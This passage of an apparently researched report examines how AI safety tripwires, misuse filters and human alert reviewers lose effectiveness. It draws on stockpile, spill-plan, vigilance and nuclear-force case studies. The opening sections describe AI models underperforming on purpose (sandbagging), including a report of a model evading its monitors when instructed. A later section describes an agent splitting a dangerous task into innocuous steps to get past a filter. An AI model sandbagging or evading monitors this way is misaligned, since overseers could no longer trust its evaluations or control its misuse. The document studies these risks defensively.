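In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Good answers with the password proved that a model had the ability, and the researchers then tried to recover it without the password.

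Further training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks that required long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used. When they had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for good answers often worked. The researchers warned that the methods might fail when a model's hidden ability exceeds anything people can demonstrate. This is a serious limit for a threshold like Critical self-improvement, where one sign is a superhuman researcher.

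*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder version of the exercise, in which one team had to identify which of five models were underperforming on purpose. The team at first classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models. When it was allowed to train the models, it got two right. Training on a single correct example restored full performance in every model that had been underperforming on purpose, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell them apart. A tripwire depends mostly on the model's true score, so the reason the score rose matters less.

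Researchers have also tried to detect deliberate underperformance from the pattern of wrong answers. Clinicians use this method on patients who may be faking memory loss, since someone who does worse than random guessing must know the right answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested the method on small language models told to do badly. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, so the clinical test did not work on them. Reading a model's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute, since OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to evade its monitors.

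The planted case also has to be hard enough to find. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argued in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that recovering an ability from a model that gives it up easily is little evidence that the same method would work on a more capable one. In the earlier example, the detector has a 42 per cent chance of being dead after three silent years. Suppose a live detector always finds the planted ability. If a dead one would find an easy plant half the time, a success lowers that chance to 27 per cent. If a dead one would find a hard plant only one time in twenty, a success lowers it to less than 4 per cent.

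In practice, a developer could include a few locked models and a few ordinary ones in routine testing without telling the testers which are which. This would also give reviewers practice at spotting something they may otherwise never see. It would not show whether the test measures the right thing, since a team can recover every hidden answer on a quiz that has little to do with building a weapon.

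### The dispute over OpenAI's self-improvement indicator

OpenAI lists two signs of Critical self-improvement. The lagging indicator is met when generational improvements, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, happen five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this alarm would come too late. If "several" means six months, the company would have made the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold counted as crossed. The post rounded this up to about three years and predicted that the pace would keep rising past five times the 2024 rate. It argued that the other sign, a superhuman research agent, would also come too late, because by then the model would already be better than the best human researchers.

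The post also argued that nobody could measure the indicator. OpenAI had not defined a generational improvement or said how many months "several" meant. The best-measured trend was efficiency gains in the first stage of training, and even there an estimate by the research group Epoch AI ranged from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A fivefold speed-up lasting a few months might be hard to tell from noise. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside group had tested.

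No one defended the indicator in the comments under the post. One reader wanted an immediate pause, and the author replied that it was politically easier to agree on a line in the future.

The framework partly answers this objection. Either sign is enough for a crossing, and OpenAI requires extra safeguards even for models that it only forecasts will reach Critical. High is also meant to come before Critical, and the company should have made significant progress on its preparations by then. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, had earlier judged that High was "not too high" and that models below it were not frightening in this respect. High did come first, in November 2026, but it only obliges OpenAI to tighten security. The company doesn't have to halt until a model reaches Critical, so the objection still applies to the duty to halt, though OpenAI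 does get an earlier warning. The complaint about measurement is stronger, because OpenAI never defined the crossing precisely and an outsider therefore couldn't show that the company had missed it.

The post proposed halting development when a model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. METR, an independent evaluation group, already measures models this way, and an outside body would judge whether a model had reached the threshold. This proposal is much more concrete, but the test would be expensive to maintain because testers would need tasks that take two months or longer, and people to spend months doing them for comparison.

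The post also pointed out that Anthropic had used a twofold speed-up. That is a lower threshold, but a crossing might not be detected promptly. If it took a full year to confirm that the pace had doubled, two years' worth of progress would have happened by then.

OpenAI could shorten the delay without changing its definition by publishing its measured pace every quarter and treating the first month at five times the 2024 rate as a warning. It already discusses the subject in public, and in September Fortune (2026) covered two of its blog posts on the pace and risks of its model development. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), which gives it a chance to define the terms.

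## Supplies and plans that go out of date

Once a test has detected a crossing and someone has declared it, the developer must carry out a response that it may have prepared years earlier. In that time, supplies can deteriorate in storage, as when the elastic on a face mask rots, and plans can become outdated. The Covid-19 pandemic exposed both problems in governments that had expected a pandemic for years.

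### Masks and ventilators in the American stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's emergency reserve of medicines and medical equipment. Congress set it up in 1998, mainly to prepare for chemical and biological attacks. During the 2009 flu pandemic its managers sent out 85 million N95 respirators, tight-fitting masks that block most airborne particles, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. One-off emergency funding had paid for them. The peer-reviewed article *At the Epicenter of COVID-19* puts the number at 100 million and reports that the government replaced none. Australia's reserve also shrank, from 40 million masks in 2009 to 12 million in January 2020.

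*Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, puts the US stockpile at the start of 2020 at about 12.5 million N95 masks, many of them expired and unusable. The estimated need was 350 million a month, so this was about one day's supply. Rick Bright, who then ran the federal agency that develops emergency medicines, told the committee that some masks were in smashed boxes and many had rotted elastic.

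Decay explains only part of this shortage. If the government had replaced all 85 million N95s and kept them in perfect condition, they would have lasted about another week. The reserve was far too small for a pandemic, and the annual review that should have corrected this had stopped. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, found that the expert group responsible for reviewing the contents and recommending purchases did not meet from 2018 to 2020 because of a reorganisation. Managers kept buying according to a review of the 2016 inventory, which concentrated on threats such as anthrax, smallpox, nerve agents and flu. The stockpile also held no testing supplies such as nasal swabs, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The inspector general found that this was because planners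 had prepared for a flu that doctors could recognise from its symptoms.

With a limited budget, managers gave priority to products that hospitals could not buy on the open market. Masks had low priority because they were normally easy to buy. This made sense in an ordinary year, but in a pandemic every hospital wanted masks at once and several countries restricted exports. The government signed its first large contracts on 21 March 2020, for a total of 598 million N95s, and manufacturers delivered less than 2 per cent of them by the end of May.

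The ventilator story is less clear. The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that 2,109 of the ventilators were unavailable. The maintenance contract had run out in late August 2019, and a dispute over the next one delayed the new contractor, Agiliti, until late January. The health department replied, in a CNN report on KVIA's website, that 16,600 ventilators were working and the others were undergoing normal maintenance.

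The department's account is plausible. The missing machines made up 11 per cent of the total, and some are always away for servicing. ASPR, the office that runs the stockpile, says in *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance* that a contractor services every ventilator once a year, although the manufacturer recommends servicing only every two years. If the previous contractor had kept to that schedule, a five-month gap would have left no machine unserviced for more than about 17 months. California did receive 170 broken ventilators, but nobody has established whether the gap caused the faults. The gap certainly left it unclear who was responsible for the machines. Agiliti's chief executive said he did not know who had been responsible in those months, or whether anybody had.

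### Testing medicines past their labelled dates

A medicine's expiry date depends partly on how long the manufacturer had tested the medicine when regulators approved it. The date is usually one to five years after manufacture, but the medicine may last much longer. The US armed forces hold large stocks of medicines, and throwing them away on the labelled date is expensive, so since 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tested some of these stocks under the Shelf-Life Extension Program.

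Shortly before a lot (a single production batch) reaches its expiration date, the military sends sealed samples from it to FDA laboratories. The laboratories check properties such as strength, purity and appearance, and chemists use the results to predict when each will fall below standard. The lot gets a new date only if every property is expected to meet the standard for more than another year. The laboratories then retest it periodically.

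Lyon, Taylor and colleagues (2006), in *Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates*, analysed 3,005 lots of 122 products from a military programme for extending expiry dates. The programme had extended the dates of 88 per cent of the lots, by an average of five and a half years. All five lots of potassium iodide granules were still good almost twenty years after their original dates. These results probably overstate how long medicines in general last, because the military chose which lots to submit, stored them carefully and dropped ten products that did badly.

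The programme also found stock that was worse than its date suggested. Of 687 lots of atropine auto-injectors, which soldiers carry as an antidote to nerve agents, 28 per cent did not qualify for any extension, most often because a brown precipitate had formed. Other lots failed from one to eleven years after their original dates. Lyon and colleagues concluded that only periodic testing of each lot could assure its quality.

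Even a long run of passes can mislead. No lot of diazepam auto-injectors failed at the first test for six years, until the 48th did. If one lot in twenty were bad, 47 in a row would still pass about 9 per cent of the time.

Researchers at NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety, tested 3,971 stockpiled respirators. Every respirator that had an expiry date was past it, but 98 per cent of those tested still met the standards for filtering and ease of breathing, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Study of Stockpiled Respirators May Inform Decisions to Release Expired N95s* (2020). However, one lot could be protective while another lot of the same model, from the same building, was not.

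Those tests did not measure fit, and a mask with a good filter still lets in air around the edges if its strap has perished. NIOSH later tested the fit of masks that had been stored for nine to thirteen years, past their five-year limit. AIHA (2021) reported that some newly bought models fitted better than the stockpiled ones and some fitted worse. A manager who relied on the filter results alone could have issued masks that leaked, but discarding every mask past its date would have thrown away thousands that worked.

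### Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British governments ranked pandemic flu as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) quotes the briefing that Matt Hancock received when he became health secretary in July 2018. Officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent a year and deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. They assured him that they had contingency plans and a programme of work to keep them up to date.

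The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. If the chance of a pandemic was 3 per cent a year, the chance of needing the strategy within nine years was about 24 per cent. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in her *Chair's statement* (2024) that the strategy was outdated, hard to adapt and "never in fact properly tested". When Covid-19 arrived, the government did not follow or adapt the strategy, and eventually abandoned it.

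The 2011 strategy was written for a flu pandemic. Officials had rehearsed one in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, but nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns, as City A.M.'s *Covid-19 Inquiry* reported from the inquiry's findings. Planners had not considered a new disease that reached pandemic scale and required contact tracing as the first step. Updating the strategy's names and numbers would not have fixed this, because it was written for the wrong kind of emergency.

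Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have caught the mistake, but they copied the UK government's method of assessing risk and so shared its assumptions. Scotland produced its own assessment in 2018, largely by replacing British population figures with Scottish ones. Wales relied on the UK assessment, and its internal risk scores implied that it had become better able to cope with a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, the Welsh Government's most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the government's risk entries were too general and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

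### BP's plan for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people and began the largest oil spill in American history. BP's 582-page response plan for the Gulf was less than ten months old. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reported that the plan named as a wildlife expert Peter Lutz, who had died in 2005, and listed walruses, sea otters and seals as local wildlife. Some of the plan's emergency phone numbers no longer worked.

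These errors were already in the plan when BP dated it in June 2009, and the federal government approved it anyway. According to the campaign group PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, the plan also contained nothing about how to deal with a blowout in deep water, which was the accident that happened. A recent date on a plan, like the date on a box of medicine, therefore doesn't show that the contents are good unless someone has checked them.

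Other companies had nearly the same plan. Oil Change International, reporting on a congressional hearing, noted that one small contractor in Texas had written the plans of five oil companies. Three of the five plans gave a phone number for Lutz, and four discussed protecting walruses.

The response equipment was also out of date, so a correct phone list would not have stopped the oil. President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that responders had limited success with the same floating barriers, chemical dispersants and skimmers used after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill 21 years earlier. The industry had moved into much deeper water without investing comparably in spill response. The commission blamed complacency in industry and government, encouraged by high profits and the absence of major crises.

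### Plans that reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke had already described plans of this kind in *Mission Improbable* (1999), where he called them "fantasy documents". His cases included oil spill plans in Alaska before the Exxon Valdez, evacuation plans for a nuclear power station on Long Island, and American civil defence plans for nuclear war.

Clarke describes organisations that need a plan for a disaster with almost no precedent. They do not know enough to write a realistic one, but regulators and the public want to see one before a risky activity goes ahead. Planners therefore treat the disaster as a larger version of something familiar. For example, they might plan for an enormous oil spill by scaling up methods that have worked on small ones. The result looks like a working plan, so it persuades outsiders that experts have the danger under control. It can also persuade the people who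 wrote it, and Clarke did not think they were usually lying. The harm comes when the organisation takes larger risks because it believes it could handle the consequences.

BP's plan fits this account well. It was approved even though its list of experts included a dead man, so approval evidently did not depend on accuracy. The British strategy fits less well, because there had been three flu pandemics in the twentieth century and it was reasonable to prepare for another. But the planners did treat an unknown disease as a version of a known one.

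A weakness of the argument is that any plan can look like fantasy after it has failed. Most plans for rare disasters are also meant to prepare people and to reassure them. It is more useful to ask, before the disaster, whether the plan makes claims that someone could check and whether anyone has checked them. For example, someone could have called every phone number in BP's plan in an afternoon.

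The usual reply to Clarke is that planning is valuable even when the plan fails, because people learn who has the supplies, whom to call and where the bottlenecks are. The American stockpile offers some support for this. In March 2020 its managers adapted a flu distribution plan and shipped 90 per cent of their relevant stock to every state and territory in two weeks. The warehouses, transport and delivery points were useful whatever the disease, and the HHS Office of Inspector General judged this part of the response effective.

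But the managers also kept the plan's method of dividing supplies by population, which worked badly when the virus hit some states much earlier than others. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that in March New Jersey received less than 5 per cent of the N95s it had requested, while Wyoming received more than ten times its request. North Dakota received 73,000 without requesting any. The plan saved time, but the managers did not start dividing supplies by need until 19 April, the day they distributed the last of the stock set aside for states.

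When a contractor writes a government plan, the contractor learns most of the lessons from planning. Those lessons can also get lost inside government. The stockpile moved to a different office in 2018 without an integration plan, and during the pandemic its staff had to interrupt their response work to explain to new colleagues how they allocated supplies.

### AI safeguards built for earlier models and attackers

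A misuse filter goes out of date as a plan does, because attackers and models change while the filter stays the same. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of attacks when a developer first tests it. Every quarter, attackers replace a tenth of the methods in use with new ones, and the filter blocks only half of the attacks that use new methods. After three years, 28 per cent of attacks still use the original methods, and the filter blocks about 64 per cent of attacks overall. If the developer reran its original tests, the filter would still score 99 per cent, because those tests include only the original methods.

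These numbers are invented, and they may overstate the filter's effectiveness, because attackers share whatever works and would soon concentrate on the methods that get through. A new model can also make a filter obsolete, even if attackers don't change their methods. For example, a filter that checks one message at a time may miss a dangerous task that an AI agent splits into hundreds of harmless-looking steps. A developer's validation of a filter therefore goes out of date, much as a medicine does, because it may not show whether the filter works against current attacks on the current model.

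Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop criminals and terrorists, has a similar problem. AI models have become far better at hacking since 2023, and these groups may be able to use them. The same locks and access controls could have met the standard in 2025 and fallen short of it by the end of 2026, even if its wording did not change.

A developer could instead promise specific controls, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. An auditor can check that promise more easily, but the developer could still be keeping it long after attackers had found a way around the controls. A standard defined by the attackers it must stop avoids this problem, provided that someone regularly reassesses what those attackers can do. A good policy would probably contain both a general standard and a list of current controls that is updated more often.

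Some companies leave the response largely unwritten until they need it, as Google DeepMind did in its 2024 framework and OpenAI did for its Critical level. A reasonable argument for waiting is that plans written early can go out of date. Detailed safeguards written in 2023, for example, would have been designed for much weaker models.

The American government had, in effect, decided to buy masks only when it needed them, and by then everyone else needed them too. Similarly, if several AI developers reached the same threshold within a few months, they would compete for the same security engineers and outside testers. A developer can avoid much of this by deciding in advance what the safeguard must achieve, estimating how long it would take to build, and revising the technical design with each new model. It should also check simple things, such as whether the team named in the plan still exists.

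A successful response can leave a company less prepared for the next one. The stockpile supplied masks to hospitals in 2009, but nobody paid to replace them. A team that spends six months responding to one threshold crossing has six months less to prepare for the next, even though AI safeguards aren't used up the way masks are.

### Keeping safeguards fresh through daily use

A hospital that uses its oldest masks first and replaces them as it goes never has to throw any away if it uses them quickly enough. If the reserve contains S masks and the hospital uses u a year, each mask waits S/u years. That wait must be shorter than the shelf life L, so the reserve must be smaller than u × L.

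If N95s have a shelf life of five years, the country's hospitals would have to draw 70 million a year from a national reserve of 350 million to use them before they expire. A warehouse that opens only in emergencies cannot rotate its stock this way. Lyon and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the stockpile programme rotated its medical stock and kept it within its shelf life, but by 2020 the stockpile held masks more than ten years old. Nerve-agent antidotes have almost no everyday use, so periodic testing is the only practical way to keep a large reserve of them reliable.

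The equivalent for an AI developer is to run a safeguard in production before a threshold requires it, as Anthropic in effect did when it activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025. Real users quickly reveal faults that a laboratory test can miss. For example, a filter that wrongly blocks one conversation in a thousand would block 10,000 a day on a service that handles ten million. The company is better off discovering this before the threshold is crossed than just after, when it might have to choose between a filter its customers hate and no filter at all. Daily use also keeps engineers familiar with the system and gives the company a reason to fix it.

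A developer that is reluctant to start blocking users can run the filter silently, recording what it would have blocked. This takes computing power and staff time but doesn't disturb users. It is only a partial test, because an attacker who is refused will try another approach, and a silent run can't show how well the filter works against that second attempt.

Running the filter openly lets attackers practise against it, so they may know its weaknesses well by the time a dangerous model arrives. This is probably still better than introducing an untried filter at that point, as long as the developer keeps updating the filter with what it learns from the attacks. The developer could also hold back one layer of protection and test it privately.

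Ordinary traffic contains few skilled attackers and perhaps no serious attempt to build a weapon, so expert testers need to attack even a heavily used filter. A company can filter messages and restrict access to its weights all year, but some responses, such as halting development, can't be used regularly just to stay in practice.

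## Attention and skill when nothing happens

A misuse filter can run on ordinary traffic all year, but almost everything it flags for human reviewers will be harmless. Staff who interpret capability tests face a similar problem when model after model falls below the threshold. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare events. They have found that attention falls within an hour, that people who seldom see a target start to miss it, and that skills fade over months without use.

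### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to work out how long their shifts should be.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test Mackworth devised, in which volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, the pointer skipped a step, and the volunteers had to report it. Some watched for two hours without stopping, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

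Volunteers missed more skips after the first half hour and did not recover while they kept watching, but a break fully restored their performance. Psychologists call the decline during a watch the vigilance decrement. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports an initial fall in accuracy of about 10 per cent, followed by a slower decline. In later studies, at least half of the loss occurred within the first 15 minutes.

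Telling volunteers when to expect more skips made no difference. A telephone message urging them to try harder sharply improved their performance, but *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) attributes the benefit to the interruption. It reports that feedback on performance also helped, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

The vigilance decrement cannot explain why a team gets worse over three years, because a half-hour break reverses it. It is mainly a reason to keep shifts short, and it may not apply to more demanding work. In some experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout.

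### Why people miss rare targets

In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7 per cent of the targets. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at distinguishing them from harmless items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards demanding more evidence, but no reliable change in the ability to distinguish targets from harmless items.

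A simplified calculation shows how much this shift can matter. Suppose a reviewer gives every item a suspicion score. The scores of harmless items follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of dangerous items a bell curve centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer reports any item that scores above a cut-off x. If a share p of the items is dangerous, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is:

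x = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

When half the items are dangerous, the best cut-off is 1 and the reviewer misses 16 per cent of them. When 1 per cent are dangerous, the best cut-off rises to 3.3 and the reviewer misses 90 per cent, despite being just as good at telling dangerous items from safe ones. The reviewer is now wrong about fewer than 1 per cent of all items, so a manager who counts only total mistakes would judge the work excellent.

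Missing a bomb is much worse than searching a harmless bag. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off in this example returns to 1. A reviewer who hears complaints about every false alarm but never learns about the misses has good reason to set the cut-off far too high.

Some misses happen because people answer too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Participants who could not change their answers missed 10 per cent of tools when half the displays contained one, and 31 per cent when only 2 per cent did. Participants who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4 and 10 per cent at the same two frequencies, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of them had noticed the tool but had pressed "absent" too soon.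 With only ten people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a smaller effect of rarity.

The rarity of each type of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those appearing less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A screener who often finds knives may therefore still miss a rare type of bomb.

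The laboratory figures may be too high for most workplaces. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when researchers told participants after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, participants mostly hear that "nothing there" was correct. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish only their more striking results.

### False weapons in airport scanners

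Threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener flags it, the system immediately displays a message saying it was a test. Many countries require airports to use the system, and screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take more training.

It could also help screeners find real weapons by making weapons seem more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on students searching for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one, and told the students afterwards where it was, they found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, extra displays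 raised detection in the ordinary ones from 68 to 76 per cent.

But the benefit was limited to the kind of target the researchers had added. When students searched for both T and O, and the extra displays all contained just one of those letters, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the extra displays drew attention towards shapes like the added target. If the same applies at airports, inserting pictures of handguns will do little to help screeners find an unfamiliar explosive.

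The wider evidence is mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including a second searcher and enforced delays. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved. Becker and colleagues say only that threat image projection may help screeners find real weapons, because airports have mainly used it for training and monitoring.

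Threat image projection would measure how often screeners miss the inserted weapons even if it did not improve detection. An airport cannot calculate a miss rate from real weapons, because they are rare and it may never find out about the ones its screeners missed.

### Skills after months without use

A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues measured how people lose skills they do not use. Performance fell by 0.1 standard deviations within a day of training and by 1.4 after more than a year, according to *Forgetting*, a post on the blog Bet On It. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 leaves the average person performing worse than about 92 per cent of people did when their training ended.

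Without practice, accuracy fell by 1.0 standard deviations and speed by 0.32, and cognitive skills faded more than physical ones. Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is cognitive work that depends on accuracy, so someone who has not done it for a year may make more mistakes while still working quickly and confidently.

Later work makes the size of the loss less certain. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from workplace training and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. For gaps longer than a day, the loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear, steady increase as the gap lengthened. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of skills that involve movement, noted that earlier reviews had relied on a modest number of studies, mostly of short gaps. These results support regular practice,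 but a manager can't use them to choose between practice every three months and every nine.

Arthur et al. (2025) found that a little individual practice did much to maintain a team's performance, while a little team practice did not do the same for members' individual skills. A developer therefore may not need to assemble its whole decision-making group to keep each member able to read test results.

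### From laboratory volunteers to expert teams

Most of these experiments tested people working alone for an hour or two, often students with nothing at stake. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so expertise does not seem to prevent the low-prevalence effect.

It is less clear how much rarity harms slow, careful work. Fleck and Mitroff cited a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. They noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while participants in their own experiment spent less than three seconds on each display. But Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports an estimate, based on tests with radiologists, that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in breast screening.

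The experiments show even less about teams. Team members can question each other, order another test or remember a similar case from two years ago, but they can also assume that a colleague has already checked. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether having two people search the same images reduces the low-prevalence effect. No experiment lasting an afternoon can show what happens when an organisation spends fifteen years treating a team's work as unimportant. The best-documented case of this is probably the US Air Force's nuclear force.

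### Nuclear weapons nobody meant to move

In August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, armed with nuclear missiles that nobody had authorised to leave Minot.

The Defense Science Board, a group of Pentagon advisers, examined why inspections had not prevented this. In *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008), the board found that staff had at some point stopped formally recording each change of custody when they moved weapons. Staff assumed that custody changed only if a weapon was due to leave the base, so a single mistake could go unnoticed. Inspectors regularly examined every step from taking weapons out of storage to handing them to the aircrew, but the board found no inspection report that had questioned the new habit.

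The flight did not make the inspections much stricter. Over the next eight months, official inspectors passed 20 of 21 units. Inspectors from a separate defence agency took part in those inspections and judged five units unsatisfactory, so at least four of those five officially passed. The Defense Science Board found the pass rate hard to believe. The Air Force required no formal qualifications of its inspectors and did not train them for the job.

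The defence secretary, Robert Gates, also asked one of his predecessors, James Schlesinger, to lead a wider review, the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management. Its report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), traced the problem to decisions over the previous fifteen years. After the Cold War, the Air Force had lowered the rank of jobs that involved daily work with nuclear weapons and had moved that work into organisations with other priorities. Young missile officers could expect to spend the rest of their careers working on space. Nuclear exercises were rare and involved few units, and training had almost disappeared. No single command was responsible for the nuclear mission, and some airmen no longer considered it vital.

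Schlesinger's second report found a "distressing degree of inattention" among senior military and civilian officials across the department, but it also found that the Navy had looked after its nuclear weapons credibly, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009). Submarine crews had been on watch for just as long without firing a missile, so a long quiet period cannot fully explain the Air Force's decline. One difference was that Navy inspectors had to cite a specific written rule for every fault they reported, while Air Force instructions had become so vague that inspectors and units argued over what the rules meant.

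The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* complained that some of the task force's recommendations had more to do with promoting nuclear weapons than with fixing the problems. That is a reason for caution about the task force's view of the mission's importance, but it does not affect the evidence on inspections, which the Defense Science Board gathered separately.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

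The officers who would launch America's land-based missiles took a written test every month. The pass mark was 90 per cent, according to Raatz (2014), in *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*. But WKNO (2014) reported that superiors at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana expected 100 per cent and based promotions only on the test.

Officers there responded by texting each other the answers. Investigators discovered this by accident in 2013, when they searched officers' phones during a drug inquiry (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). They investigated 100 of the base's launch officers, who numbered about 190, and cleared nine, so almost half of the base's launch officers had been involved. Nine commanders lost their posts and the head of the missile wing resigned.

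In January 2014, two months before the dismissals, when investigators had implicated only 34 officers, Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, ordered the entire missile force to take another test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reported that 95.6 per cent of the 472 officers who took it passed, in line with previous years. If they took that test honestly, most officers had never needed to cheat to pass. Cheating turned a pass into a perfect score, which probably had very little to do with the ability to launch a missile but mattered a great deal for an officer's career. Edward Warren, a former missile officer, told NPR that the choice was to join in or "not have much of a career", according to GBH's *To stop cheating nuclear officers ditch the grades* (2014).

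Commanders also learned very little from the test. When nearly everyone scores close to 100, commanders cannot use the scores to identify officers who need help, and cheating hides any they might otherwise have found. Low status made this worse, because officers in a neglected job had few ways to stand out besides their scores.

The official investigation found that leaders had demanded high scores while "tacitly condoning" help for colleagues who might fall short, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The Air Force also ran a broader improvement programme and a separate study of how it trained and evaluated missile crews. All three reviews largely agreed, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). By July 2014 the Air Force was giving written tests less weight.

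The missile crews had taken monthly tests for years, and in 2008 the Schlesinger task force had called for more rigorous inspections. More checking can make the problem worse if people mainly learn to produce clean results.

### Reviewing alerts that are almost always harmless

Reviewing monitoring alerts at an AI developer resembles baggage screening. Reviewers may make hundreds of quick decisions a day, nearly always that the alert is harmless. If a reviewer reads 200 alerts a day and one in 10,000 is genuine, the reviewer will see a genuine one about every 50 working days.

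If the developer adds four realistic fake cases a day, the apparent rate of genuine alerts rises from 0.01 to about 2 per cent, while the reviewer's workload grows by only 2 per cent. If the reviewer catches 64 of the 80 fakes shown over 20 working days, the true detection rate for such cases is probably between about 71 and 89 per cent. The five or so genuine alerts in a year are too few to give an estimate that precise, even if someone later discovered every miss.

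The fakes need to vary. If they all imitate last year's attacks, the results from Becker and colleagues suggest that reviewers will get better at spotting only those attacks. The developer can also let reviewers reopen an alert they have just closed, which takes almost no effort and would catch the sort of hasty mistake that Fleck and Mitroff found. Managers should decide how many false alarms they will accept for each genuine case caught, and should not criticise reviewers who stay within that limit.

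A small group may review new models' capability results a few times a year and spend days on each model, so Mackworth's clock test is weak evidence about how well they do it. Reviewers' expectations and fading skills are probably greater risks than lapses in attention. A reviewer who has cleared ten models in a row may explain away a worrying result from the eleventh. Known-positive tests give reviewers practice at concluding that a model has triggered a tripwire.

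Testers' status is harder to fix. If a company promotes the people who build its products faster than the people who test them, its best testers will notice. The Schlesinger task force's findings suggest checking how senior the head of testing is, whether testers go on to better jobs, and whether executives attend when the team presents a clean result.

A company that ranks its reviewers by the share of fakes they catch could repeat the problem at Malmstrom, because reviewers would gain by telling each other what the fakes look like. The company would do better to score the team, include some cases so hard that nobody catches them all, and treat misses as a guide to what to practise. If a team catches every fake for six months, the fakes are probably too easy or the reviewers have learned to recognise them.

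## Why commitments are loosened before they bind

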